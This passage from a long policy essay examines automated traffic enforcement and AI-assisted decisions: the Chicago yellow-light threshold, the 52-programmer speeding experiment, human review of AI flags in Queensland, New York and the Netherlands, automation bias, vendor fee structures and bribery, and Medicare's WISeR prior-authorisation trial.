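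The missing tenth of a second, in which a car at 30 mph travels about four and a half feet, could have made a difference only to drivers who entered the junction within a tenth of a second of the light turning red. Anyone who entered later would have run the red even after a full three-second yellow, so it would go too far to call all 77,000 tickets wrong. The main objection is that an unannounced change to one number decided whether tens of thousands of people owed $100. The change also left hearing officers to choose their own threshold, so two drivers with the same evidence could get different results.

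### Fifty-two programmers and one commute

Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested how much choice programmers still have when the rule is simple and the data is good. Hartzog and Conti presented the paper, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, at a robotics law conference at Stanford in April 2013, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). The researchers used a sensor in a car to record its speed over an hour-long commute. They gave 52 programmers the speed data and the speed limits along the route. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets.

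The law against speeding looks ideal for automation. Speeding is usually a strict liability offence. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability* explains that this means a driver can commit it without knowing or intending to. A program therefore doesn't need to assess the driver's state of mind and only has to compare the car's speed with the limit.

The researchers asked one group to implement the letter of the law, another to implement its intent, and a third to work from a detailed software specification that had been through legal review. The programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Programs that followed the letter of the law issued far more tickets than those that followed its intent. The reviewed specification reduced the differences between programs in its group but did not remove them.

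An invented example shows how this can happen. A car's speed is recorded once a second on a road with a 30 mph limit. It travels at 31 mph for 20 seconds, at 30 for five, and at 38 for ten. A program that treats each reading above the limit as a violation issues 30 tickets, while one that treats each unbroken period of speeding as a violation issues two. Adding a tolerance of 5 mph to the second program reduces its count to one, and a tolerance of 10 mph reduces it to zero. Each of these programs is a defensible version of "do not exceed 30 mph", since the rule does not define when one violation ends and the next begins, or how much excess to ignore.

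A programmer makes these choices once for everyone, possibly without noticing that there was a choice, whereas police officers make them at the roadside, where a driver can argue with them and a court can later ask for their reasons. Hartzog told Ars Technica that coding a simple law is "significantly more complicated than one thought" (*Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"*, 2013).

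The experiment probably overstates how much real camera programmes would differ. Its programmers had no legal training, and a fixed camera photographs a passing car once, so it rarely has to decide whether a long stretch of speeding is one violation or hundreds. That problem becomes serious when the data are continuous, as they would be if cars reported their own speeds. Tolerances matter with any camera, though, as with Chicago's choice of a tenth of a second. The third group's result is the most useful to a buyer because it suggests that a lawyer's approval of the specification is worth having, but that the finished program still needs testing.

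### A procedure for checking the rule

Every rule in the software needs a named legal source. For a speed camera, the sources are the statute that permits the authority to enforce by camera and the order that sets the limit on that road. Someone with no stake in the programme's revenue should confirm that the right official signed the order, that the authority published it as the law requires, and that it covers the camera's location. The record should also give start and end dates, so that the software stops issuing tickets when a temporary order expires. Following the Croydon judgment, the authority's actual reason for making the rule also needs checking, which is harder because the reason may appear only in minutes and speeches.

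A legal check costs little compared with the wrongful fines it could prevent. The disputed A20 fines come to about £6.6 million. A check with only a one in a hundred chance of catching a fault on that scale would prevent £66,000 of wrongful fines on average, far more than a few days of a lawyer's time would normally cost.

The authority should also publish the enforcement threshold and any measurement tolerance, and explain how they relate to the legal limit. A reasonable objection is that drivers who know that tickets start at 10 mph over the limit may treat the higher number as the real limit. Some programmes, including those in Minneapolis and Pittsville, still publish their thresholds. An authority that keeps its threshold secret should at least deposit a dated copy with a court or auditor, so that it cannot change the number unnoticed.

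Before launch, lawyers, engineers and the people who will hear appeals should agree on a set of test cases and write down the correct result for each. They should do this before seeing what the software produces, or they may talk themselves into accepting its answers. The most informative cases lie close to a boundary:

| Test case | Choice that it exposes |
|---|---|
| A car travels at exactly the threshold speed | Whether the threshold itself counts as a violation |
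| A yellow light lasts 2.95 seconds against a minimum of 3 | Whether the minimum applies to the setting or the measured time |
| A car passes one minute before a new limit takes effect | Whether the software uses the order's start time and the correct clock |
| Two cameras record the same car within 30 seconds | Whether the driver has committed one violation or two |
| A car passes while roadworks hide the sign | Whether anyone can suspend enforcement, and how quickly |

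Another way to find hidden choices is to have two programmers code the rule separately, then run both versions on the same data. Where the results differ, either someone has made a mistake or the rule is ambiguous. A lawyer rather than a programmer should resolve any ambiguity. The same test suits an AI agent that receives its policy in ordinary language, because the wording leaves such choices to the model.

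More rigorous methods exist for complicated rules. *Programming Languages and Law* (Grimmelmann, 2022) describes M++, a language that researchers designed for the French tax code. Its programs follow the structure of the tax law, which makes them easier to compare with the text, and the language suits mathematical proofs of correctness. Such a proof can show that a program meets its formal specification, but not that the specification captures the law or that the law is in force. A fully verified program could therefore still have issued the A20 fines.

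Approval at launch doesn't cover later changes to the system. Chicago's threshold for yellow-light duration changed when the city switched vendors, and a 2019 upgrade to variable speed cameras in England led to wrongful fines that the UK government has promised to refund. After any change to the software or vendor, the authority should rerun the agreed test cases and then process a few months of stored events with both the old and new versions. In Chicago, that comparison would have revealed a batch of newly accepted flags whose yellow lights all lasted between 2.9 and 3.0 seconds.

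Signs need separate checks because they can change without any action by the authority, as the stray 50 mph sign did. An inspector should drive the route in each direction, by day and at night, after every change and at regular intervals, and keep dated photographs. If a sign is missing or wrong, the authority should suspend ticketing at that site and find the last date on which it can show that the signs were right.

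## Human review before a decision is issued

Most camera programmes have a person review each flag before anyone receives a penalty. Mistakes are easiest to stop at this point, because a reviewer can reject a mistaken flag with one click, before the vehicle's owner has to do anything. How much the review protects drivers depends on the share of mistaken flags that reviewers catch, which programmes rarely publish.

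### Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras

The Australian state of Queensland uses image-recognition AI to find drivers who are holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt properly. An outside vendor owns and manages the system. Its staff check every photograph that the AI flags, in a version cropped to protect people's identities, and pass the likely offences to the Queensland Revenue Office. Two people there review each case before the office issues a fine. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the numbers for 2024:

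| Stage | Cases examined | Cases passed on | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 208.4 million | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Reviewers at the vendor | 2.7 million | 137,000 | about 5% |
| Reviewers at the revenue office | 137,000 | 114,000 (fines) | about 83% |

Human reviewers rejected about 96 per cent of the cases the AI flagged, and nearly all of those rejections happened at the vendor. A high rejection rate doesn't by itself show that the AI is bad, because a system that flags every doubtful photograph will have most of its flags rejected but will miss fewer offences. The auditors describe the large number of vendor reviews as a way to check more of the AI's work while its accuracy improves. The percentages are slightly imprecise because the AI can assess the same photograph more than once and the count of fines includes some that the state later withdrew.

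The table leaves open how many of the 114,000 fines were wrong. Reviewers at the revenue office rejected about 23,000 cases. Suppose that all those rejections were right, and that the reviewers caught a share *c* of the wrong cases that reached them. Then

wrong fines = 23,000 × (1 − *c*) / *c*

The published figures don't show what share of the wrong cases the reviewers caught. If they caught 90 per cent, about 2,600 wrong fines went out, or 2 per cent of the total. If they caught half, 23,000 did, or 20 per cent.

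Queensland's transport department audits the system every week by comparing the AI's results with human assessments. An audit office official told a parliamentary committee that the department also uses the results of these audits to train the model (Queensland Parliament, *Public Briefing*, 2025). The audits can find cases where the reviewers and the AI disagree, but not photographs that both misjudge. A model trained on the reviewers' assessments will also learn their mistakes.

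The auditors mainly criticized the department for never having done a full ethical risk assessment of the cameras, although state policy had been requiring one for a year. The department had done a privacy assessment that touched on discrimination and accountability. It also had no central list of the AI systems it was using. It promised to assess the cameras by the end of 2025.

At the committee's hearing, the chair, James Lister, described a problem that such an assessment might have caught. He said that some of his constituents had for years kept a doctor's letter in the glove box excusing them from wearing a seatbelt, and that police officers at the roadside had accepted it. After the cameras arrived, these drivers were fined and learned that they now needed a new form. A reviewer looking at the photograph could not have known about the letter.

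### Wrong tickets that reviewers approved

In 2012 a Baltimore speed camera recorded Daniel Doty's Mazda at 38 mph in a 25 mph zone. That December the *Baltimore Sun* reported that the photographs on his ticket showed the car at a red light with its brake lights on, and that a short video showed it standing still while traffic crossed in front of it. The ticket had still passed the city's review. Auditors later judged more than one in ten of the tickets they checked to be wrong, and police had approved those tickets too.

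New York's bus-mounted cameras failed on a larger scale. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's buses, uses cameras from Hayden AI to detect vehicles blocking bus lanes. In 2024 the programme wrongly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles on two routes, according to NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*. More than 870 of them were legally parked on East 79th Street, in spaces that interrupt the bus lane and had not been entered correctly in the software. Most of the other mistaken tickets went out during what should have been a 60-day warning period, as Rose (2025) reports in *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers*.

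The city's transport department says that a person reviews every camera violation, but it would not explain how its reviewers had missed these errors. They may have approved the tickets issued in the warning period because the videos showed real violations and the mistake was in the start date, which the videos don't show. The tickets for legally parked cars are harder to excuse. One driver, Johnatan Cuji, pointed out that the photograph on his ticket showed his car outside the bus lane. Another, George Han, received about a dozen tickets and had little success contesting them until a television station covered his case.

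A Hayden AI executive told Rose that the errors "had nothing to do with the AI" and came from a configuration issue. That is probably true, but it does not help the drivers much. A reviewer who checks only whether the AI has recognised a parked car will approve every ticket that a wrong map produces. To catch the error, the reviewer needs to see the parking rules for that stretch of kerb next to the picture on the screen.

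In the Netherlands, police fined Tim Hanssen €380 in November 2023 for holding a phone while driving. He says he was scratching his head. Hanssen, who works with AI, obtained the photograph, found that his hand was empty and wrote a blog post on how the camera had probably gone wrong, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI falsely accuses, fines artificial intelligence expert of using phone while driving*. The person who checked the photograph had made the same mistake as the AI, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. In July 2025 another Dutch driver said that a camera had mistaken the ice pack on her jaw for a phone (PetaPixel's *Dutch Woman Fined $500 After Traffic Camera Mistakes Ice Pack for Phone* (2025)).

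These two photographs were ambiguous in a way that Doty's were not, because a hand at the ear looks like a phone call to a person as well as to a machine. Adding a second reviewer helps only if the second would make different mistakes. If each reviewer misses one bad flag in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss one in a hundred, but if both misread the same pictures, the second adds almost nothing. A second photograph taken a moment later would probably help more than a second reviewer.

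### A few seconds per case

Few figures have been published on how long reviewers take. The best come from Dutch parking enforcement, where camera cars read the plates of parked vehicles and look them up in a national register of parking rights. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, surveyed municipalities that use these cars in *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026). A person always reviews a flagged case before the fine goes out. Of nine municipalities, four review cases entirely from an office, three send someone to the street in doubtful cases, and two always check on the spot.

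The employers set no time limit for the office reviewers, but the authority notes that the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5 found they judged dozens of images a minute. At 20 images a minute, a reviewer has three seconds for each. That may be enough to compare a number plate with the computer's reading of it, but it is very little time to notice a disabled parking card behind a windscreen or work out that someone is unloading a car.

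The authority estimated that more than 10 per cent of the fines were wrong, because owners had successfully contested about 10 per cent and others had presumably paid without objecting. That figure overstates the share caused by machine errors. In Amsterdam in 2025, owners contested 17.7 per cent of fines and won 63.9 per cent of those objections, according to Agora Verkehrswende's *Zuverlässigkeit von Scan-Fahrzeugen in Amsterdam (2025)* (2026), so the city cancelled about 11 per cent of all fines. But 81 per cent of the successful objections involved a driver's mistake that the city chose to forgive. Errors in scanning, interpreting or transmitting data, or in the parking database, accounted for another 16 per cent, or about 1.8 per cent of all fines. The share of uncontested fines with such errors is unknown.

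New York's cameras issue more than 40,000 violations a day, and the city declined to tell NBC how many people review them. Reviewing each violation for 30 seconds would take about 333 hours a day, or roughly 48 people looking at footage for seven hours each. At an assumed wage of $40 an hour, that would cost about 33 cents per ticket, and the fine is at least $50. A city that gives its reviewers three seconds per violation therefore can't easily argue that longer reviews would cost too much.

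### Who may lawfully decide

Vendors usually see flagged cases first, so someone has to settle how much of the decision they may make. Florida's courts gave two answers. One came in *City of Hollywood v. Arem* (2014), in which a state appeal court held that the city's arrangement with American Traffic Solutions was unlawful. Under their contract, the company reviewed images from red-light cameras and dropped those it judged not to meet the standard for a violation. A city officer saw only the rest. If the officer clicked "accept", the company's system produced the citation and the company sent it out. Florida law gave the power to issue citations to officers, and the court found that the city had handed too much of that power to a private business.

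The Florida Supreme Court took a different view four years later in *Jimenez v. State* (2018), a case about the city of Aventura. State law allowed a city's "agent" to review camera images before an officer issued a citation, and the court held that a vendor could be that agent. The vendor could sort images according to the city's written guidelines, as long as a trained officer then decided whether there was probable cause and whether to issue a citation.

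*Jimenez* seems the more workable rule. Vendor staff in Queensland rejected more than 2.5 million flags, and drivers would probably gain little if police officers had to do that work instead, since rejecting a flag lets the driver off. Safeguards are needed for the decision to accuse someone. The written guidelines still matter because they let an outsider check whether the vendor is sorting by the city's standards or its own.

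Dutch law goes further than either Florida case by letting a municipality authorise a parking company to impose the fine in its name. The fine is still legally the municipality's decision, even if none of its employees has looked at the photograph. Six of the nine municipalities in the Dutch survey had outsourced parking checks.

These rules all specify who decides, but not how carefully that person must review each case. An officer who clicks "accept" every three seconds may satisfy the law in *Jimenez* without giving drivers much protection.

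### Why reviewers agree with the machine

Automation bias, which Danielle Citron feared in hearing officers, also affects reviewers at this earlier stage. It leads people to accept a wrong recommendation despite the evidence in front of them, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. Doty's ticket is an example of the first error. The legally parked cars in New York are closer to the second, since reviewers got no warning that the map was wrong.

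People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer is looking for wrong flags. Staff at Queensland's vendor reject 19 cases out of 20, so rejecting is routine. At the revenue office, staff approve five cases in six, and approving becomes more routine as the earlier stages improve.

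An AI's advice can strongly sway people even when it is biased. In the 2025 experiments reported in *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose among job candidates, with or without advice from a simulated AI. Participants picked candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favoured one race, their choices matched that bias up to 90 per cent of the time.

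Expertise only partly protects reviewers from errors in automated advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, received six written cases with diagnostic advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained planted errors. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for the doctors who received sound advice. The trial was small and had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. It does suggest that telling reviewers to be careful is not enough.

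In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) compared 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms with research on how people behave in that role. He objects that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies do harm by making a flawed system look safe. An agency can adopt an algorithm that it could not otherwise defend, point to the person who checks the output, and blame that person when something goes wrong. The incentive to add a reviewer is strong where some safeguards apply only to decisions made solely by machine, as in European data protection law. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

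New York's response to its 3,800 wrong tickets fits his description well. The city cited its human reviewers as a safeguard, then refused to say how many it had. Queensland fits less well, because reviewers there rejected many cases and the programme would be indefensible without their review.

There is also evidence that people can catch a machine's errors in real work. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff who screened reports of child neglect and abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using a computed risk score. A technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had separate information about the case from the call and official records, which a reviewer of traffic photographs usually lacks.

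That difference explains much of the apparent conflict in the evidence. A reviewer who sees only the data the machine used can catch obvious errors, such as flagging a stationary car, but has little evidence with which to challenge more plausible ones.

### Designing a review that catches errors

The most useful change is to give reviewers evidence that the machine did not use. One Dutch supplier shows them the make and colour of the car registered under the plate, so they can spot a misread plate. Some parking systems query the payment database again at night, in case it was out of date when the scan car passed. For bus lanes, the equivalent is a current map of the kerb and the date fines begin.

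Reviewers should also record what they see before they learn what the AI concluded. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of slowing people down with 199 participants, including making them decide first and making them wait for the AI's advice. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. Hiding the AI's conclusion is harder with traffic cameras, because reviewers know that it flagged every photograph in the queue. Mixing in some photographs that the AI did not flag would remove this clue and would also reveal some missed violations.

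Software can easily enforce a minimum review time per case, but reviewers may just wait it out without examining the image. A minimum time therefore works best alongside a question that requires examining the image, such as which hand is holding the phone.

Rejecting a flag must take the reviewer no more effort than approving it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. Those who had to correct each error they reported were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A form that requires three fields of explanation for a rejection and none for an approval will have the same effect. Reviewers should still give a reason for each rejection, but they could choose it from a short menu, and approvals should require a reason too. Reviewers also need authority to stop a whole batch when they see the same fault repeatedly.

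Queensland's figures don't show *c*, the share of wrong flags that reviewers catch, but planted test cases could measure it. Airports already test screeners this way by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. A camera programme could stage photographs of drivers scratching their heads or holding ice packs, and add them to the queue without telling reviewers. If reviewers at the Queensland Revenue Office caught 270 of 300 such cases, *c* would be between about 86 and 93 per cent, and by the formula above, roughly 1.5 to 3.3 per cent of fines would be wrong. The estimate would be reliable only if the staged photographs resembled the errors that reach the office. The tests would also make wrong flags more common in the queue, which should help reviewers notice them.

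The rejection rate is worth tracking for each camera and each reviewer. If cases are assigned randomly, a reviewer who rejects 2 per cent of flags while colleagues reject 17 per cent is either careless or unusually ready to accept the AI's flags. A low rate across the whole office could mean that the AI is very accurate or that reviewers are inattentive, and the planted cases can show which. Auditors also need some of the rejected flags. The Dutch police's phone-detection camera deletes the data on them immediately, according to Overheid.nl, the government's register of algorithms. This protects drivers' privacy but prevents anyone from checking the rejections later. Keeping a small random sample with faces and plates blurred would be a reasonable compromise.

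Some errors become visible only when several cases are viewed together. One of the four largest Dutch cities limits a car to three parking fines in two weeks, after which the system alerts staff to investigate. Each of George Han's tickets in New York might have looked plausible to a hurried reviewer, but he received a dozen for the same car on the same street, and the Dutch city's rule would have alerted staff by the fourth.

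## Paying the vendor

Vendors' employees throw out most mistaken flags before any official sees them. If the contract pays the company $10 per ticket and nothing for a rejected flag, an employee who is unsure about a photograph may be more inclined to approve it.

### Why cities hire vendors

A town that wants two speed cameras needs someone who understands radar, a link to the vehicle register, secure storage and a way to post notices, but it would use each for only a few hours a week. A vendor can spread the cost over many towns and use what it learns from mistakes in one town to improve its work in the others. The vendor often buys the equipment too, so the town can start without borrowing. In New York, Verra Mobility installs and repairs about 2,000 cameras and runs the image archive, which few city departments could have built themselves.

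The town avoids an upfront cost, but drivers may pay later. The Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Seven Red Flags in ATE Contracts* examined camera contracts from 17 jurisdictions. Some let the vendor add its own charges for postage, processing or card payments. Others included debt collection at little or no cost to the city and let the vendor recover its expenses from drivers who had not paid. A procurement officer comparing bids may choose the cheapest without noticing that drivers will pay the difference.

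### What each kind of fee rewards

Baltimore paid its vendors for each ticket. The city's inspector general called this a "bounty system" that could put volume ahead of quality control, according to *Baltimore, Maryland Inspector General Blasts Lack Of Camera Oversight*. The vendors sent police about 2,500 tickets a day, and two officers spent around three hours on them, or about nine seconds per ticket. The vendors therefore had little reason to check tickets closely, and the police had little time to do so.

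A vendor that receives a share of the fines gains from more fines, larger fines, and pursuing people who haven't paid. A flat monthly fee, which the Fines and Fees Justice Center found to be more common, removes the reward for each extra ticket. Some flat-fee contracts add a cap, often called "cost neutrality", under which the city never pays the vendor more than the cameras bring in. City councils like the cap because it means the programme cannot lose money.

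The cap brings back much of what the flat fee removed. Take a camera that issues 1,000 tickets in a busy month and 60 in a quiet one, with a $50 fine that every owner pays. The fees here are invented:

| Vendor's fee | Income in the busy month | Income in the quiet month | Gain from one more ticket in the quiet month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 per ticket | $8,000 | $480 | $8 |
| 15% of fines | $7,500 | $450 | $7.50 |
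| $4,000 a month | $4,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| $4,000 a month, capped at fine revenue | $4,000 | $3,000 | $50 |

In the quiet month, the vendor with the capped fee keeps all of each extra fine until revenue reaches $4,000. A successful camera produces quiet months by reducing speeding, and as real speeding falls, a larger share of the flags are wrong. The capped fee therefore gives the vendor the strongest reason to forward doubtful flags at the cameras where they are most common.

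A flat fee per camera rewards a vendor for having many cameras under contract, whether or not they are useful. New York pays Verra for each active camera, and the New York City Comptroller found that the city had overpaid by $107,483 for cameras that were offline, inactive or relocated, because the invoices didn't list which cameras they covered. The city was also paying close to $4,000 a month for each of 40 mobile cameras. In six months that the auditors sampled in 2022 and 2023, it deployed an average of 19 of them, so it spent about $84,000 a month on cameras that were not in use.

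Changing the vendor's fee also doesn't remove the city's own financial interest in the fines. The Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Caution* (2024) argues that governments come to depend on the fines and then resist reform. It recommends spending any revenue on one-off projects, so that no department's annual budget relies on drivers continuing to speed.

### Bribery in Chicago

The worst scandal in the American camera business was over contracts in Chicago. John Bills, a senior official in the city's transport department, helped Redflex win the red-light camera business there in 2003 and then expand it, until the company's contracts were worth about $124 million. Federal prosecutors showed that Redflex gave him hundreds of thousands of dollars in cash, along with hotel stays, golf outings and the use of a condominium in Arizona. Some of the money went through a friend of his, whom Redflex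 hired as a contractor and paid bonuses as the number of cameras grew.

A jury convicted Bills on all 20 counts in January 2016. The judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to pay about $2 million in restitution. Karen Finley, who had run Redflex's American business, pleaded guilty and received 30 months, and the friend received six months. In 2017 Redflex agreed to pay Chicago $20 million to settle the city's lawsuit.

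A ban on paying per ticket would not have prevented this, because the bribes got more cameras installed. That kind of corruption is easier to detect if someone outside the programme checks why each camera is where it is. New York's auditors compared camera locations with crash and speed data, and asked why five high-ranking streets had no camera. They concluded that the city had placed its cameras properly.

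In a milder case, Baltimore's inspector general concluded that the mayor's chief of staff had tried to steer a contract to Xerox, but did not establish whether the official received anything of value in return.

### The price of a doubtful flag

A simple model shows how large a penalty has to be before a vendor paid per ticket will hold back doubtful flags. Let *f* be the fee for each ticket and *d* the damages that the vendor pays for each wrong ticket that someone discovers. Let *p* be the probability that a particular flag shows a real violation, and *q* the probability that a wrong ticket comes to light. Forwarding the flag earns *f* and costs (1 − *p*) × *q* × *d* on average, so a vendor that cares only about money forwards it whenever

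*f* > (1 − *p*) × *q* × *d*

Suppose the fee is $10 and the city wants the vendor to reject any flag that is less than 95 per cent likely to be a real violation. The damages for each error must then be at least 10 ÷ (0.05 × *q*). If errors are found only when owners challenge their tickets, *q* might be 0.03, as in the earlier illustration of Baltimore's cancelled tickets, and the damages would have to be about $6,700. If random audits reveal half of all errors, $400 is enough.

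The smaller amount is much easier to put in a contract. Courts may refuse to enforce damages that are far out of proportion to the loss, and a vendor could object on those grounds to paying $6,700 for a wrong $40 ticket. But finding half of the errors by random audit means rechecking at least half of the tickets, which would be expensive to do carefully.

Charging the vendor for the estimated number of errors would avoid this. Suppose an auditor rechecks 1,200 random tickets out of 700,000 and finds 60 wrong, or 5 per cent, which suggests about 35,000 wrong tickets in all. If the vendor is charged for all 35,000, it pays for every wrong ticket on average, as though *q* were 1, and damages of $200 per error are enough. The bill would be $7 million, the same amount the vendor earned in fees. A fair contract would use the lower end of the margin of error, a little under 4 per cent here, so that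 the vendor does not pay for an unlucky sample.

The model assumes that the vendor can judge *p*, that looking closely costs nothing, that every forwarded flag becomes a ticket, and that the vendor keeps its fee when the city cancels one. It also leaves out the vendor's reputation and hope of renewing the contract, which should make it more careful than the formula predicts. Diligent police review can make the vendor less careful, because it pays no damages for a wrong flag that officers catch before it becomes a ticket. Chicago partly corrects this by requiring that most of the flags a vendor accepts pass a second review.

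Taking back the fee when a ticket proves wrong is too weak a penalty. A vendor that loses only its $10 earns nothing, the same as if it had rejected the flag, so it still gains by forwarding everything.

A flat fee makes *f* zero. If the vendor pays for wrong tickets but not for missed violations, its safest course is to reject anything doubtful or, taking the model literally, to reject everything. New York's vendor, which was paid per camera, rejected some flags carelessly. In four of the ten sampled cases that it had rejected because no vehicle was present, the auditors could see one. The contract can correct for this by also charging the vendor *m* for each real violation it rejects. If auditors check accepted and rejected flags equally thoroughly, the vendor forwards a flag when *p* × *m* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *d*. To set the threshold at 95 per cent, *d* has to be 19 times *m*,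 for example $190 for a wrong ticket and $10 for a missed one. By choosing that ratio, the city openly decides how many speeders it would let go to avoid fining one innocent driver.

### Maryland's rule after Baltimore

Maryland already banned paying camera contractors by the ticket, but only if the contractor "operated" the cameras. Local governments, including Baltimore, said they were the operators and kept paying by the ticket. After Baltimore's errors became public, the legislature passed the Speed Monitoring Systems Reform Act of 2014, which extended the ban to contractors that administer or process the tickets. The act let existing contracts continue until June 2017.

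The Act also made vendors liable for mistakes. If more than 5 per cent of a vendor's violations in a calendar year are erroneous, it owes damages of at least half the fine for each erroneous one, plus whatever the local government has refunded. Maryland's fine was then a flat $40, so the minimum was $20 per error. In October 2025 the state replaced that fine with a scale from $40 to $425, so the minimum damages now rise with the recorded speed. This is sensible, because a false accusation of extreme speeding costs the driver more.

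The 5 per cent threshold is harder to defend. Under the $40 fine, a vendor with 5,000 erroneous violations out of 100,000 owed nothing, while one more error would have cost it at least $100,020 plus refunds. A vendor near the threshold has strong reasons both to be careful and to dispute how the city classifies each error. A vendor with an error rate of 2 or 3 per cent can let it rise to 5 per cent without owing anything. The rule also depends on somebody counting the errors, which Baltimore's transport department did not do until auditors asked. Charging damages from the first error, based on an independent sample, would remove the sudden jump and most of the reason to dispute classifications.

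### Medicare pays for refusals

Since January 2026 the US government has been trying a similar payment scheme in medicine, where a wrong decision can leave someone in pain. Traditional Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and some disabled people, used to require approval before treatment (prior authorisation) only rarely. A six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) now requires it for some services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The services include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. A doctor can skip the request, but a company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

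Six companies do the reviewing, and the agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), encourages them to use AI. Medicare's ordinary contractors receive the cost of their reviews, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The WISeR companies instead receive a share of the spending that they avert. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes the payment for refusing a request, which amounts to

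payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality adjustment

The benchmark is Medicare's average spending on that service in the region. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) explains that the discount allows for claims Medicare would have refused anyway, so if its ordinary contractors used to reject 3 per cent, the company's savings shrink by 3 per cent. The quality adjustment depends on accuracy and speed. With a benchmark of $2,000, a discount of 3 per cent, full marks for quality and an invented payment rate of 10 per cent, the company earns $194 for a refusal and no such payment for an approval.

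CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* responds to the charge that this rewards denials. A qualified clinician has to review every refusal, so software cannot refuse on its own. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like, at the company's expense, and ask to discuss the case with another clinician. The company receives only one payment however many times it refuses the same request, and loses that payment if the patient or doctor wins an appeal. CMS also audits decisions, reduces payments for inaccuracy and can expel a company from the trial.

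Some of these safeguards are stronger than others. Losing the payment after an appeal has the weakness of taking back a $10 ticket fee, since the company only returns to where an approval would have left it. The expense of resubmissions does more. Suppose that the clinician's review of a refusal costs $40, that handling a resubmission costs another $40, and that approving a request automatically costs almost nothing. If a share *r* of wrong refusals comes back and gets reversed, a wrong refusal earns the company on average

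194 × (1 − *r*) − 40 − 40 × *r*

which is positive until *r* reaches about 66 per cent. Doctors have more reason to resubmit than drivers have to contest a fine, because they want to treat the patient and be paid for it, so *r* may well be high. For patients whose doctors give up, the company keeps the money. The audits matter most for them, because a lower quality score reduces what the company earns on all its refusals, including the correct ones.

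Appeals are also hard to use because the right of appeal applies to denied claims, and a claim exists only after someone has provided the treatment. A patient who wants to appeal a refusal therefore has to find a doctor willing to provide the treatment anyway, and may have to pay for it. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* lists such out-of-pocket costs among the harms of prior authorisation in general.

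Medicare has good reason to check these treatments. Doctors under traditional Medicare earn more by doing more, and CMS cites an estimate that the programme spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. CMS also points to earlier prior-authorisation schemes. Under one, half-yearly spending on five outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and Botox injections, fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million four years later. Another, for routine ambulance trips, showed no harm to patients. However, Medicare's ordinary contractors ran those schemes without a share of the savings. The results support prior authorisation but provide little evidence about paying reviewers for refusals.

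The launch went badly. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous" and full of red tape. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the agency's records and released about 1,000 pages. Writing for the group, Cohen (2026) says in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the records show widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of patient harm. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) describes letters in a later release in which CMS confronted four of the six companies. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days when the limit was three. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. Innovaccer's online portal in Ohio missed an extended deadline,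 and CMS threatened to withhold the company's payments.

Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of the backlog. Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start, and said neither had affected clinical decisions. The delays look more like the result of a rushed launch than of greed, since a company gains little from annoying its client. The letter to Virtix Health, in Washington, bears more directly on the payment formula, because CMS complained of "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the agency's guidance. The letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. In a survey by Washington's hospital association, 16 hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two.

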